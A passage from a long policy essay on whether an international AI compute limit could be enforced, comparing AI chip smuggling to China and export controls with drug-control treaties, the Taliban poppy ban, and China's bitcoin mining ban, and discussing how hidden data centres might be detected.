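Customs officers have intercepted very little. Operation Gatekeeper yielded more than $50 million in Nvidia products and cash. Malaysian officers found 72 servers worth about $13 million at Kuala Lumpur airport in June 2026, according to The Standard's *Malaysia customs seizes AI chips worth 13 mln at Kuala Lumpur airport*. The 74 Taiwanese servers that got through were worth roughly $40 million, so the 56 that were seized would be worth about $30 million. These seizures total a little over $90 million. At the price of the Supermicro servers, the smuggled chips in Epoch AI's central estimate would be worth nearly $12 billion, so the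 known seizures amount to less than 1% of that.

A seizure should hurt a chip smuggler more than a cocaine smuggler, but that hardly matters if seizures are very rare. Even if Epoch AI is right that a quarter of the trade is eventually discovered, most of those discoveries come after the chips have arrived.

Refused sales have stopped more smuggling than seizures have. The Justice Department's *Chinese National and Two U.S. Citizens Charged* describes an order for 750 servers, worth about $170 million, that the Georgia defendants allegedly placed in October 2023 in the name of a Thai company. The server seller noticed that someone on an email worked for a Chinese company, and the chip maker could not confirm that the Thai company was the real user. The deal collapsed even though the buyers had paid over $20 million, and a second order, for 500 servers, collapsed the next year. The first order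 alone was worth almost twice as much as all the seizures above. Smaller dealers seem to face fewer checks, judging from the Justice Department's *U.S. Citizens and Chinese Nationals Arrested for Exporting Artificial Intelligence Technology* (2025), in which a Florida front company registered as a property business allegedly bought A100s from an Alabama electronics dealer, and officers stopped two of its four shipments.

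### Nvidia's account

Nvidia long maintained that there was no evidence of diversion. In July 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Chinese distributors had sold over $1 billion of restricted Nvidia chips in three months, according to a reprint titled *Nvidia AI chips worth $1B smuggled to China after Trump export controls*. Nvidia replied, according to the reprint, that building data centres from smuggled products was "a losing proposition". Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, also argued that servers weighing thousands of pounds were too big to smuggle. As cases accumulated, Nvidia stopped denying the trade existed and instead stressed that it was small and that distributors were responsible for preventing it.

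In its defence, Nvidia says the Georgia case shows that "our due diligence process works well" and that the would-be smugglers received no chips from it, according to the trade magazine CRN's *US Indicts Three In Second Nvidia AI Chip Smuggling Case*. It says it investigated the Taiwan case and found no sign that its employee knew about the alleged diversion by people at other companies. Huang told members of Congress on 1 December 2026 that Nvidia had obeyed the export laws and had not sold restricted chips to any customer it believed was diverting them. The Straits Times' *US Department of Justice sent Nvidia subpoenas for help* reports that prosecutors have subpoenaed Nvidia as a witness, not a suspect. After hearing Huang, the Republican chairman of the House Foreign Affairs Committee accused him of "wilful blindness".

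Nvidia and some officials disagree about what should arouse suspicion. Nvidia has approved sales to young companies that allegedly lacked the data centres to use the chips. It says that such a company's growth plan is an opportunity for America, while some officials regard it as a warning sign. GZERO Media's *How China gets the AI chips it's not supposed to have* reports that checks on buyers often fall to local salespeople at Nvidia and Supermicro, who have an incentive to sell. Even if Nvidia is honest, it can miss diversion this way, because the people best placed to notice an odd order lose money if they stop it. Drug companies and pharmacists were in the same position during the American opioid crisis.

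Source control requires that a large producer have more to lose than to gain from smuggling. The chip cases suggest that this is true of the producer, but much less true of its staff, its distributors and the distributors' customers. No one has alleged that chips disappeared from a TSMC factory. In the known cases, they went missing after a legal sale, when no one was required to keep track of them.

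### Why the test is imperfect

The American controls differ from an international compute limit in ways that mostly make smuggling easier. Until recently, they bound few governments other than the American one. Taiwan plans to adopt export controls that fully match the American ones but does not have them yet, so its prosecutors rely on charges of forgery and breach of trust. Malaysia introduced its own controls in 2025, under American pressure.

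The trade is also unusually safe inside China. Chinese law does not forbid reselling the chips, so dealers can advertise, sign contracts and sue for payment. Universities publish their purchases, and most of the institutions that C4ADS identified have ties to the Chinese government and the defence industry. American cocaine dealers, by contrast, charge a large premium for the risk of prison and robbery. If China made reselling chips a crime, the resale premium would probably rise, and some buyers would give up.

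But a Chinese ban would also make the trade harder to measure. Reporters counted vendors by looking at online shops, and Epoch AI found the Malaysian gap because Chinese customs recorded the servers. Both kinds of evidence would largely disappear if the trade went underground, so the detection rate might fall even as policing improved.

Many of the buyers are companies in China, a rival state that wants to overcome the American controls. They have electricity, engineers and buildings, and they do not need to hide a data centre from their own police. An illegal developer in a country that enforced a compute limit would have to hide both buying the chips and using them. More chips are therefore probably smuggled now than would be under a treaty that China joined, and the smuggling so far provides little evidence about whether illegal training could stay hidden.

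The export controls also leave source control largely untested. The United States restricts where chips may go, but neither it nor Nvidia continuously counts them after a sale. If prosecutors are right, the Supermicro case shows that replica servers can fool an inspector who visits only occasionally. Software that requires each chip to respond to a signal would detect a replica, and so would an inspector who tried to switch it on.

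### How each view reads the record

The pessimists can point to the growth in smuggling. By Epoch AI's central estimates, the computing power smuggled each year tripled between 2024 and 2025, from 159,000 to 480,000 H100e, while the US government was tightening its rules. Smugglers have used routes through Malaysia, Thailand, Taiwan, Vietnam and India, which looks like displacement. Some diversion may start in the United States. CBS News found that some American companies with Chinese owners had bought advanced chips and then leased or sold them to firms in Southeast Asia, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Nvidia AI Chips Reach Chinese-Linked Firms, Raising US Security Concerns* (2026). Some of those transfers may have been legal.

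Growth in chip smuggling is weaker evidence than it seems, for the same reason that growth in cocaine output is. If the computing power of new AI chips doubles every nine months, as Epoch AI estimates, legal supply grows about two and a half times a year. A threefold rise in smuggling is only slightly faster, and the uncertainty intervals are too wide to show whether the two rates differ. Epoch AI also attributes part of the increase to a change in the law. In April 2025 Washington stopped sales of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, which pushed buyers to the black market. That supports the pessimists' view that a stricter ban can enlarge an illegal trade, but it doesn't show whether policing that trade is useless.

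People who think imperfect policing still works can cite the resale premium and the failed Georgia orders. Their case depends on how many chips China would have bought without controls, which no one knows. If Chinese companies would have owned a fifth of the world's AI computing power, the controls have halved their share. If they would have owned 11%, smuggling and domestic production have replaced nearly all the computing power the controls took away.

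Every chip on Epoch AI's list came from a legal factory, and two alleged channels account for most of the computing power. Supporters of source control can therefore argue that closing a few channels might matter a great deal. The concentration may be misleading, though, because investigators and reporters find a $2.5 billion scheme more easily than a hundred small ones, and the vendor counts from 2024 suggest plenty of small deals. Pessimists and supporters of source control would expect different results from the same crackdown, and which side is right depends on how much of the trade small dealers handle.

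Serial numbers could help settle it. Suppose investigators have a list of A chips that they know left the legal supply chain, and someone then examines B smuggled chips in China, chosen at random, and finds that M of them are on the list. The total number smuggled is then roughly

N = A × B / M

If the list had 100,000 chips and 500 of 2,000 chips examined in China were on it, that would imply 400,000 smuggled chips and a detection rate of 25%. If only 200 were on it, that would imply a million smuggled chips and a rate of 10%. Biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake in the same way. Epoch AI's five overlapping cases cannot be used for this because both lists came from the same reports. Nvidia and the server makers have the serial numbers, and prosecutors could obtain them, but a random sample of chips in Chinese data centres would require the Chinese government's help or extensive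 undercover buying.

Prices and quantities over time would show more about whether policing works. If the resale premium rose and the number of smuggled chips fell after a crackdown, enforcement would have made smuggling harder. If both rose, demand would probably have grown. If the premium fell while more chips got through, smugglers would have become better at it. Existing reports give prices for only a handful of deals, too few to show a trend.

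The arrests in the Supermicro case in March 2026, and the licences that Washington began to require in November for advanced chips going to several Southeast Asian countries, could test source control as the 1995 closure of the two companies that supplied methamphetamine makers did. China regularly publishes customs data on servers from Malaysia, Thailand and their neighbours. If imports from Malaysia drop and those from another country rise by the same amount within a few months, the data will support the pessimists. A fall that lasted for years would support source control, and a partial recovery at a higher price would be closest to what Reuter and Caulkins would expect.

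## Whether governments will police a trade that pays

The arguments so far mostly depend on governments wanting their bans to work, but not every party to a treaty can be relied on to want this. Some governments are too poor to police their own countryside, some gain more from a trade than they lose by it, and some employ officials who take a share of the profits.

### What the treaty body can do

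The INCB checks governments' accounts of legal drugs and is also responsible for confronting governments that do not enforce the rules. It has no police and cannot impose fines. Article 14 of the United Nations convention sets out the steps it can take, which become gradually more public.

If the Board has "objective reasons to believe" that a government is seriously endangering the treaty's aims by failing to carry it out, the Board can propose consultations or ask for an explanation. It can also propose consultations with a government that has broken no rule, if the country has become an important centre of the illegal trade or risks becoming one. The Board keeps these exchanges confidential. It may then call on the government to take remedial measures or propose a study of the problem, but the government would choose how to run the study and could turn down any expert the Board offered.

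If the government neither explains itself nor acts, the Board may report it to the other parties, the UN Economic and Social Council and the Commission on Narcotic Drugs. The Board may then recommend that the parties stop importing drugs from the country, exporting drugs to it, or both, but they are free to ignore the recommendation. Each decision under Article 14 requires two thirds of the whole Board, or nine of its thirteen members. The government can attend the meeting, bring an embargo before the Council, and have its own views printed in the Board's report.

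The Board has never gone as far as an embargo, according to IDPC and GDPO (2023), the second a research group at Swansea University. They also point out that an embargo would apply to legal drugs. It would cut off a country's hospitals without affecting its traffickers, who never used the legal channels. A Board that exists partly to get morphine to patients has good reason to avoid one.

Afghanistan is the main public case. The Board invoked Article 14 against it in 2000 (press release, *Narcotics Control Board Urges Full Support to Afghan Authorities*). In 2005 the Board's president said the article would "remain invoked" until the country made significant progress (UN Information Service, 2005). The consultations were still open in 2016, when a later president complained that donor countries seemed to be losing interest in helping (IDPC, *The Brussels Conference*, 2016). Afghanistan's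 poppy-growing area rose from about 82,000 hectares in 2000 to a record 328,000 in 2017.

The Afghan government of those years did not control much of the land where the poppies grew, so threatening it would have achieved little. By July 2019 the Board had turned to Article 14 bis, which lets it recommend technical and financial aid with the government's consent, and was asking UN agencies for urgent help (*President of International Narcotics Control Board calls for urgent assistance*, 2019). Aid was a sensible response to a state that could not enforce the treaty, but the convention offers little that is stronger for dealing with a state that is able to enforce it and unwilling to.

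### Putting one country's money behind the rules

The United States tried to impose the missing penalty by itself. From 1986 Congress required the president to judge every year whether each major drug-producing or transit country was cooperating fully against the trade. The government held back half of most aid until he decided. A country that failed lost most of the rest, though not humanitarian or anti-drug aid, and American representatives at the World Bank and similar lenders had to vote against loans to it. The president could waive the penalties if he thought American interests required it.

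Colombia failed the US drug-certification review in 1996 and 1997, after evidence emerged that the Cali cartel had put millions of dollars into President Ernesto Samper's election campaign. Losing aid could change the behavior of politicians faster than that of coca farmers. At the end of 1997 Colombia's congress amended the constitution to again allow the extradition of Colombians, which traffickers had fought for years. But coca planting roughly doubled between 1995 and 1998, partly because the crop was moving in from Peru.

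In 1997 the United States certified that Mexico was cooperating against drugs, less than two weeks after the Mexican government had arrested the general in charge of its anti-drug agency for working with a cartel. Colombia was denied certification that year. Mexico was a much bigger trading partner, and critics in Congress concluded that trade had influenced the decision. In 2002 Congress changed the process so that the president no longer has to certify each country and names only those that have "failed demonstrably" to make substantial efforts.

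The list still depends on politics. In September 2025 President Trump put Colombia back on it for the first time since the 1990s, with a waiver that let aid continue. He also named Afghanistan, citing stockpiles and growing methamphetamine production, although the poppy harvest there was close to the smallest on record. Those were real problems, but an Afghan farmer or official could reasonably conclude that cutting the opium crop by 95% had gained the country nothing from Washington.

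### The Taliban's poppy ban

The Taliban announced their ban in April 2022, eight months after taking power, and gave religious grounds for it. UN News' *Afghanistan opium production jumps fivefold as farmers find ways round Taliban ban* (2026) puts Afghanistan's share of the world's illegal opium before the ban at about 80%. What followed was one of the largest reductions in a drug crop that any government has achieved:

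| Harvest | Poppy, hectares | Opium, tons |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | 232,000 | about 6,200 |
| 2023 | about 10,800 | about 330 |
| 2024 | 12,800 | about 430 |
| 2025 | 10,200 | 296 |
| 2026 | 43,300 | just under 1,500 |

The Taliban had also banned the crop in 2000, and that ban lasted until the American invasion a year later. The drug treaties had little to do with either ban. The Greek news site Newsbeast (2026) reports that officials now describe the current ban as a major achievement and use it to seek international legitimacy. The ban has therefore served both their beliefs and their foreign policy. Three such harvests in a row make it hard to maintain the pessimists' claim that no government can suppress an established drug crop.

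The UN's survey for 2023 estimated that Afghan farmers' income from opium had dropped by 92% in a year, from $1.36 billion to $110 million, after the Taliban banned poppy growing. Two years later, 85% of families in northern provinces had been unable to replace what they used to earn from poppy, according to Euronews (2025). Farmers told Reuters that wheat barely covered its costs. They also blamed a two-thirds fall in the price of cotton on Pakistan's closure of the border, which shut out a main buyer. Fruit and nut trees are another alternative, but they take years to bear and need reliable water.

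The price of opium rose from less than $100 a kilogram before the ban to about $730 in the first half of 2024 (UN Geneva, 2024), then fell to about $570 in 2025 and $500 in 2026. A hectare yielding 34 kilograms, roughly the 2026 average, therefore produces opium worth $17,000 at traders' prices, compared with at most $3,400 at the old price. The authorities reported destroying 22,000 hectares in 2026. If that is true, and if UNODC's total excludes those fields, as it says, farmers planted about 65,000 hectares and lost a third. At those odds, a planted hectare would yield opium worth $11,300 on average, still more than three times its value before the ban. This ignores punishment, which may be severe, but it shows how a successful ban, by raising the price, gives farmers more reason to defy it.

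The 2026 survey suggests that many farmers took the risk. They hid small plots among cereals or inside walled compounds, and planted and harvested at different times to confuse inspectors, according to the Paraguayan newspaper ABC Color (2026). Good rain also raised the yield from the previous 29 kilograms per hectare. The harvest fetched $525 million at the first sale, up from $134 million in 2025, though UNODC cautions that this money belongs to traders, not farmers. Since 2018, only 2022 had brought in as much.

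UNODC's figures depend on satellite images because it cannot survey systematically on the ground. It could not verify the Taliban's eradication claim. The Taliban reply that UNODC failed to subtract the fields they destroyed and that the true area is about half its estimate. Even the Taliban's figure would be double the previous year's total.

Poppy growing also moved to areas where the government is weaker. Before the ban, most poppies grew in the south-west, the Taliban's heartland. About three quarters of the 2026 area was in the north-east, above all in mountainous Badakhshan, where protests against eradication in May and June left several people dead. *Afghan Opium Poppy Cultivation on the Rise* (Bjelica 2026), a report for the Afghanistan Analysts Network, draws on interviews with farmers and with two Afghans who had gone to grow poppy in the borderlands of Pakistan and Iran. The authorities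 in India and Pakistan destroyed 13,200 hectares of poppies in 2023, more than double the 2022 area, according to KabulNow (2026), although the increase may partly reflect more determined policing. UNODC reported that methamphetamine seizures in and around Afghanistan were about 50% more frequent by the end of 2024 than a year or so earlier.

A government with its own reasons to enforce a ban cut the trade by 95% and held it there for three harvests, using a degree of force that few democracies would accept. In the fourth harvest, with prices still high and farmers still poor, about a quarter of the old output came back, much as some drinking returned during Prohibition. The next two or three harvests will show whether this is a setback or the start of the ban's collapse.

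### Governments that left openly

Some governments openly stopped enforcing part of the Single Convention. Uruguay legalised the production and sale of cannabis in 2013. The INCB protested that this broke the treaty, and its president accused the country of "pirate attitudes". No state proposed an embargo. The practical trouble came from banks. When pharmacies began selling cannabis in 2017, American banks warned Uruguayan banks that American law forbade handling the money, and the Uruguayan banks threatened to close the pharmacies' accounts. Several pharmacies stopped selling cannabis.

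Canada followed by legalising cannabis in 2018. Its foreign minister, Chrystia Freeland, had told senators that legalisation would contravene some of the country's treaty obligations. Canada remained a party, and the INCB expressed regret. The United States could not credibly object, because a growing number of its own states had licensed cannabis shops and the federal government did little to stop them.

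Bolivia took the more formal route of leaving the Convention and applying to rejoin with a reservation for the traditional use of coca leaf. Millions of Andean people chew the leaf, and the Convention required governments to abolish the practice. Bolivia's withdrawal took effect at the start of 2012. A third of the parties, 62 states, could have blocked its return on these terms by objecting, but only 15 objected, and Bolivia rejoined in early 2013.

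None of the three governments suffered much under the treaty itself, and the system survived. Cannabis and coca leaf are among the milder substances it covers, and all three governments went on prosecuting cocaine traffickers. This tolerance probably helped keep nearly every state inside the treaty. A compute limit has less room for such tolerance. If a large producer of chips or a leading AI developer followed Canada and declared that it would train larger systems under its own regulations, the remaining parties would be limiting themselves while the danger grew elsewhere.

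### Police who worked for the trade

Other governments can at least see when a country openly departs from a treaty, but officials can also protect traffickers in secret. Genaro García Luna was Mexico's secretary of public security from 2006 to 2012 and ran the federal police during the government's war on the cartels. In February 2023 a jury in New York convicted him of taking millions of dollars in bribes from the Sinaloa cartel, and a judge later sentenced him to more than 38 years in prison. According to prosecutors, the cartel received safe passage for its cocaine, warnings about investigations and information about its rivals. Much of the evidence came from former traffickers who hoped for lighter sentences, and García Luna denies the charges.

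Throughout those years Mexico had all the laws that Article 36 requires. It arrested and extradited many traffickers, some of whom were presumably the cartel's competitors. The United States gave it large amounts of anti-drug aid and never placed it on the list of countries that had failed demonstrably. A foreign official who judged Mexico by its statutes, arrests or seizures would have thought its government was making an exceptional effort.

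Corruption at that level would be harder under an AI treaty in one way, since foreign inspectors inside the large data centres would not answer to the local minister. But Scher and colleagues' draft would mostly leave small clusters to the national police, who would also decide which tips to follow. One official who knew the date of every raid could protect many sites of 100 H100e each.

### The agency that polices chips

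The US government is the one most committed to controlling AI chips, but the agency responsible is small. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) had around 600 employees and a budget of about $191 million in 2025, which Congress raised to roughly $235 million for 2026. Its staff handle licences and investigations for every sort of controlled export, including goods bound for Russia and Iran. Epoch AI's central estimate is that smugglers took nearly $12 billion worth of chips to China in 2024 and 2025. The Drug Enforcement Administration has more than 9,000 employees and spends over $3 billion a year. It also has the help of state and local police, who make most American drug arrests but don't look for export violations.

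BIS posts about a dozen officers abroad to check that buyers are who they claim to be. CNAS's work on chip smuggling found that one of them was responsible for all of Southeast Asia and Australia. In recent years the bureau has carried out more than a thousand overseas checks annually, on goods of all kinds. It can visit a site in China only with the Chinese authorities' cooperation.

In 2023 the US Bureau of Industry and Security fined the disk-drive maker Seagate $300 million for selling about $1.1 billion of drives to Huawei without licences. In 2026 the chip-equipment maker Applied Materials agreed to pay about $252 million over shipments to SMIC. That was twice the value of the shipments, the legal maximum for a civil penalty of this kind. Offenders can also go to prison for up to 20 years.

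Whether the maximum fine would deter a chip smuggler depends on the resale premium and the chance of having to pay. If he buys servers for $1 million and sells them to a Chinese buyer for $2 million, he gains $1 million and risks a $4 million fine, so he breaks even if one sale in four leads to the full penalty. At a 50% premium, he gains $500,000 and risks $3 million, and the break-even chance falls to one in six. Even if a quarter of diverted chips are eventually detected, as Epoch AI guesses, few cases end in the maximum fine. A smuggler who feared only fines would therefore usually profit at the 100% premium. His company may also be a shell with no assets to seize. Prison is the stronger deterrent, provided he lives in a country that can extradite him to the United States.

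BIS can hurt Seagate and Applied Materials badly because they have buildings, shareholders and a continuing need for licences. This supports the argument for controlling supply at the source and suggests that a small agency gets more from watching a few large sellers than from chasing brokers.

### Rules that change with trade policy

A government's willingness to keep the same rules matters more than a shortage of inspectors. The US government has changed its policy several times since the start of 2025. In January 2025 the Biden administration published the AI Diffusion Rule, which required a licence for advanced chips sent almost anywhere. In May, days before companies had to comply, the new administration told enforcement staff to ignore it, according to Mondaq's *BIS Rescinds Its AI Diffusion Rule And Issues Compliance Guidance*. Officials were drafting narrower curbs on Malaysia and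 Thailand by the middle of that year, according to the Bangkok Post, but did not issue them until November 2026. In the meantime companies could buy chips for data centres in those countries without a licence, and Chinese firms could rent the computing power.

The rules on companies owned by blacklisted ones followed a similar path. In September 2025 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) extended its restrictions to firms at least half owned by blacklisted companies, which closed an easy way around the list. Within weeks, it suspended the rule for a year as part of a trade truce with China (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2025). It has since extended the suspension, according to PolicyRisk's *Three Chinese Chipmakers Lose Their Special U.S. Export Privileges*.

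The largest reversal came in December 2025, when President Trump announced that Nvidia could sell its H200, a more capable chip than the H100, to approved customers in China, with a quarter of the revenue going to the US government. The bureau's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) made the change formal in January. Officials had previously presumed they would refuse such exports to China, but they now judge each application on its merits. The rule caps the volume at half of what the company sells to American customers and requires checks on the buyers.

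From December 2025 to May 2026 the administration approved shipments of nearly 900,000 advanced Nvidia and AMD chips for Chinese companies, according to licensing data released by the House Foreign Affairs Committee and reported in Head Topics' *US Adds AI Chip License Rules for Five Nations*. That is about twice as many chips as Epoch AI estimates smugglers moved in the previous two years, although approved chips do not always ship. Supporters argue that the sales keep Chinese developers dependent on American technology, and a government may reasonably prefer a taxed trade to a smuggled one. But a compute limit could not survive if each party were free to license exceptions and take a share of the proceeds.

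Then the policy tightened again. On 19 November 2026, according to its website, the Bureau of Industry and Security published a new interim rule that formally ended the AI Diffusion Rule. *Controls In The Cloud* (2026), a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight, lists the five countries that now need licences for advanced chips: Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil. Buyers with American headquarters are exempt if they meet reporting requirements. The United Arab Emirates, for which the department had eased controls in July, also needs licences except for dealings among approved companies.

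The same rule covers rented computing. A seller needs a licence if it knows the chips are going to a data centre, anywhere in the world, that gives companies based in China and certain other countries more than a set amount of computing power. The Vanguard USA (2026) cites a calculation that the threshold equals the maximum output of about 750 H100s. The National Law Review reports that BIS is accepting comments until 19 January 2027 and may still revise the rule.

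BIS will judge applications partly on how well the destination country runs its own export controls and how closely it works with American officials. Asianet Newsable reports that Commerce will watch for countries that tolerate evasion and may restrict imports from them. This resembles the old drug certification but improves on it, because the United States can withhold the very chips that Malaysia wants, whereas the aid that Colombia lost had little to do with cocaine. In the week before the rule came out, Malaysia's trade minister announced that data centres there would have to disclose their chip imports and electricity use. The threat of losing legal supply may persuade governments to police smugglers, which the INCB's embargo never could, but Washington will have to apply the standard more evenly than it did to Colombia and Mexico.

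### Whether fear would supply the motive

The history of drug control suggests that governments enforce a ban when they want the result for themselves. Governments of coca-growing countries have often had weak reasons to want it, because much of the harm from cocaine falls on users abroad while the income stays at home. People who favour a compute limit argue that AI would be different. If they are right about the risk of extinction, a government that tolerated an illegal training run would endanger its own citizens as much as anyone else's, and no bribe or tax revenue could make up for that.

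A calculation with invented figures shows how strong this motive could be. Suppose that letting banned training continue would earn a country $2 billion, that policing it would cost $1 billion, and that the government values its country's survival at $100 trillion. Enforcement is then worthwhile if it reduces the chance of a catastrophe by more than three in 100,000. A president who took the danger even moderately seriously would therefore have reason to enforce the ban without prompting from an international board.

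A sceptic would answer that few governments may ever make that calculation. A leader who regards extinction as science fiction will consider only the $3 billion. One who believes in the danger may still trust his own country's developers to be careful, and fear a rival's developers more. And if several other countries are cheating, his own enforcement hardly reduces the risk, so it may no longer seem worth the money. Belief in the danger would then make cooperation possible but not certain, because each government would also need to believe that the others were trying. Even where a president is convinced of the danger, some customs officers may still be corrupt.

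Nuclear weapons are the closest existing test, and they give some support to both sides. Governments, including those that never signed the Non-Proliferation Treaty, guard bomb material far more closely than poppy fields, and no terrorist group is known to have bought enough for a bomb. Yet Abdul Qadeer Khan, who had led Pakistan's uranium-enrichment programme, sold the technology to Libya, Iran and North Korea. He confessed in 2004, and President Musharraf pardoned him the next day. How much the Pakistani state knew is still disputed.

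American policy on chip exports is weaker evidence than it seems that governments will not police a profitable trade. Washington restricts these exports mainly to stay ahead of China, and selling China older chips can be consistent with that aim. Stronger evidence would be a government that publicly accepted the argument that AI could cause human extinction and then gave up a control in exchange for a tariff deal.

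Better evidence would be enforcement that requires a government to give something up. Making it a crime to resell smuggled chips within China would hurt the country's own AI companies, so Beijing would be unlikely to do it just to please Washington. Prosecuting a favoured national company for an unreported training run would be just as convincing, as would a budget for chip inspectors that kept growing in a year without a scandal. If governments instead sign a limit, pass the statutes and leave enforcement to an office of a few hundred people, they will be treating AI much as many of them have treated drugs.

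## Whether illegal computing can be hidden

To enforce a compute limit, a government has to find the computers. Drugs are hard to find because they are small and give off no signal. A million doses of fentanyl fit in a shoebox. AI chips in use run day and night, and almost all the electricity they draw turns into heat, which their owner has to get rid of. The chips also need people to install them, repair them and pay the bills. How much this helps the police depends on how many chips are in one place.

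### What shows from outside

Koopmanschap and Barten compared what sites of different sizes reveal, allowing about one kilowatt for each H100e:

| Size of site | Power draw | Cooling equipment | Similar sites |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100e | 10 MW | Cooling towers or very large chillers | 335 to 1,325 data centres worldwide draw at least this much |
| 1,000 H100e | 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers, as on a hospital or hotel | Between 1,325 and 30,000 data centres worldwide |
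| 100 H100e | 100 kW | Ordinary air-conditioning units | Millions of businesses in the United States alone |

Cooling equipment is the most revealing feature of a data centre in satellite images. Cooling towers are economical only above 5 to 10 megawatts, and they usually serve big buildings. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings larger than 18,500 square metres have one, compared with 3% of smaller ones. A data centre with 10,000 H100e needs only about 2,000 square metres, so a row of towers beside such a small building looks unusual. A site with 100 H100e fits in a 12-metre shipping container and has no distinguishing features on the outside.

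The 10-megawatt limit for reliable satellite detection comes from a single analysis, in which Joshua Clymer wrote a program to pick out data centres in satellite images. It found every one above 10 megawatts in his sample and missed all four below that size, which drew between 0.5 and 3.2 megawatts. Four misses are weak evidence that the method can't find small sites, since a method that found half of them would still miss all four one time in sixteen. Intelligence agencies may also see more than public researchers can. But no owner in the sample was known to be hiding a data centre. Koopmanschap and Barten think nobody could rule out a carefully concealed site of 10,000 to 100,000 H100e, though the upper end would be difficult to hide.

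Electricity records are a separate source of evidence. A data centre, unlike an office, draws nearly the same power at 3 a.m. as at noon, but so does a cold store or a telephone exchange. Ansari (2026), in *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, points out that no one has published the rate of false alarms for detecting AI training from power use. Even a low rate could send police to many innocent sites. If a country had 20,000 ordinary sites that draw about a megawatt and ten illegal clusters of the same size, a test that flagged 95% of the illegal sites and only 5% of the ordinary ones would pick out nine or ten illegal clusters and 1,000 innocent businesses, or about a hundred innocent sites for each illegal one. Ordinary sites that draw 100 kilowatts number in the millions, so power records are useful mainly for checking suspects whom the police already have.

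The draft treaty by Scher and colleagues sets a limit of 16 H100e, far below anything in the table. That much hardware draws about 16 kilowatts, roughly as much as two electric cars charging at home or sixteen of the lamps that cannabis growers use. The satellite limit is 625 times larger. Scher and colleagues describe their limit as "likely to be challenging" and say they chose it partly because a lower one would be even less feasible.

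A limit that police can't check from outside may still be worth having. Drug laws forbid possession even though police discover only a little of it, and the ban lets prosecutors charge a dealer whom police never saw make a sale. If AI chips were regulated similarly, someone caught with 50 undeclared H100s would have broken the law whether or not investigators could prove what he had trained on them.

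### Why finding hidden chips is the weakest point

Koopmanschap and Barten divide enforcement of an AI treaty into three problems. Governments must stop owners of monitored chips from using them for banned work, make sure new chips go only to monitored sites, and find existing undeclared chips.

They expect the first two problems to remain manageable even if dangerous AI comes to need much less computing. Inspectors in a monitored building can watch each chip and cut the power if they can't tell what the chips are doing. New chips come from a few factories, where governments can count them. The third problem, finding hidden sites, gets harder as the amount of computing needed falls, because smaller sites look more like ordinary buildings and there are far more buildings to consider. Small sites also have fewer workers, who leave fewer records. A treaty could solve the first two problems and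 still monitor only the chips that owners chose to reveal.

If controls on new chips worked perfectly, governments would need to solve the third problem only once, when the treaty began, because no one could add to the hidden stock after that. The size of the stock on that day would therefore matter a great deal.

Koopmanschap and Barten use Epoch AI's data to estimate how many AI chips are unaccounted for. Of about 20.2 million chips produced, Epoch AI could trace 15.7 million to the company that owned them. Of the other 4.5 million, it attributed 1.12 million to China without naming an owner, and 3.36 million to a mixture of smaller companies and unknown buyers. Koopmanschap and Barten think researchers could trace many of these too, which would leave roughly a million chips unaccounted for. If all of them were as fast as an H100, they could fill 10,000 sites of 100 chips each.

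Chips can also be hard to locate even when their owner is known. Epoch AI identified the sites that house only 15% of the chips, though it looked only for large sites. A government could do better, since it can demand sales records and send officers to ask a company where its chips are. These methods work less well on companies that exist only on paper than on companies that want to stay in business.

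### China's ban on bitcoin mining

The closest historical test of a ban on computing is China's ban on bitcoin mining. Miners run warehouses full of specialised computers that compete to solve numerical puzzles, and the winners receive new coins. In May 2021 a committee of the State Council, China's cabinet, called for a crackdown, and provinces began closing sites within weeks. In September the central government said it would phase out the whole industry.

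The Cambridge Centre for Alternative Finance, a research institute at the University of Cambridge, estimated China's share of the world's bitcoin mining as follows:

| Month | China's share |
|---|---|
| September 2019 | about 75% |
| April 2021 | 46% |
| July and August 2021 | 0% |
| September 2021 | 22% |
| January 2022 | 21% |

The zero is misleading. The Cambridge researchers got their data from mining pools, which are groups of miners who combine their computing and share the rewards. The cooperating pools handled well under half of the world's mining, and they located their members by internet address, so a miner who connected through a foreign server appeared to be abroad. The researchers thought it unlikely that an industry could vanish and then rebuild a fifth of the world's capacity in a month. They suggested that many miners had kept working in secret and had disguised their location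 until they felt safer.

Many machines did stop, however. The bitcoin network's total computing power fell by about half between May and July 2021. This total can be worked out from the speed at which miners solve puzzles, without knowing where the miners are. Much of the equipment then went abroad, a clear case of displacement, and Kazakhstan's share of world mining reached 18% that August.

Mining in China has since grown again. Reuters reported in November 2025 that China's share was about 14% according to Hashrate Index, a mining-data service, and 15% to 20% according to the data firm CryptoQuant. These are also estimates, but equipment sales support them. Canaan, a Chinese maker of mining machines, earned about 30% of its revenue in China in 2024, up from less than 3% in 2022.

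China probably had more mining capacity in 2025 than before the ban, even though its share of the world total fell from 46% to 14%, because world capacity grew about sixfold in the meantime. Newer machines use much less electricity for the same work, but even at the efficiency of a good recent model, China's capacity would draw about 3 gigawatts. That is 300 times the draw of the smallest single data centre that satellites reliably pick out.

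Electricity companies and local officials very likely noticed so much demand, even if the miners spread it over many sites. Some must have tolerated it. Power stations in regions such as Xinjiang produce more electricity than they can easily sell elsewhere, and miners will buy it.

Provincial enforcement in 2021 depended on how determined the authorities were. Sichuan ordered electricity companies to cut off 26 suspected cryptocurrency mining projects within days, and the companies complied. Inner Mongolia opened a hotline for reporting miners. In Jiangsu, the communications regulator looked for mining in internet traffic and announced that October that it had found about 4,500 addresses, which together used about 260,000 kilowatt-hours a day. Each address used an average of only 2.4 kilowatts, less than three H100s would need, counting their share of a server's power use. About a fifth of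 the addresses belonged to public bodies, including universities.

Xiao Yi, the Communist Party chief of Fuzhou, a city in Jiangxi province, backed a company that ran more than 160,000 cryptocurrency-mining machines and used about a tenth of the city's electricity. According to investigators, he had subordinates falsify statistics and reclassify the power use to conceal the operation. A court sentenced him to life in prison in 2023 for bribery and abuse of power. A site of that size could have been found without satellites, but the people who kept the electricity records worked for Xiao.

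China's experience with cryptocurrency mining applies only partly to AI. Mining machines work independently, so an owner can scatter them among many small buildings, whereas chips that train an AI system together must exchange data constantly and work best side by side. Miners also have to stay in contact with a pool, and Jiangsu's regulator searched for that contact. A training cluster needs little contact with the outside world, so the same search would probably miss it.

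### Stolen power and paid bills

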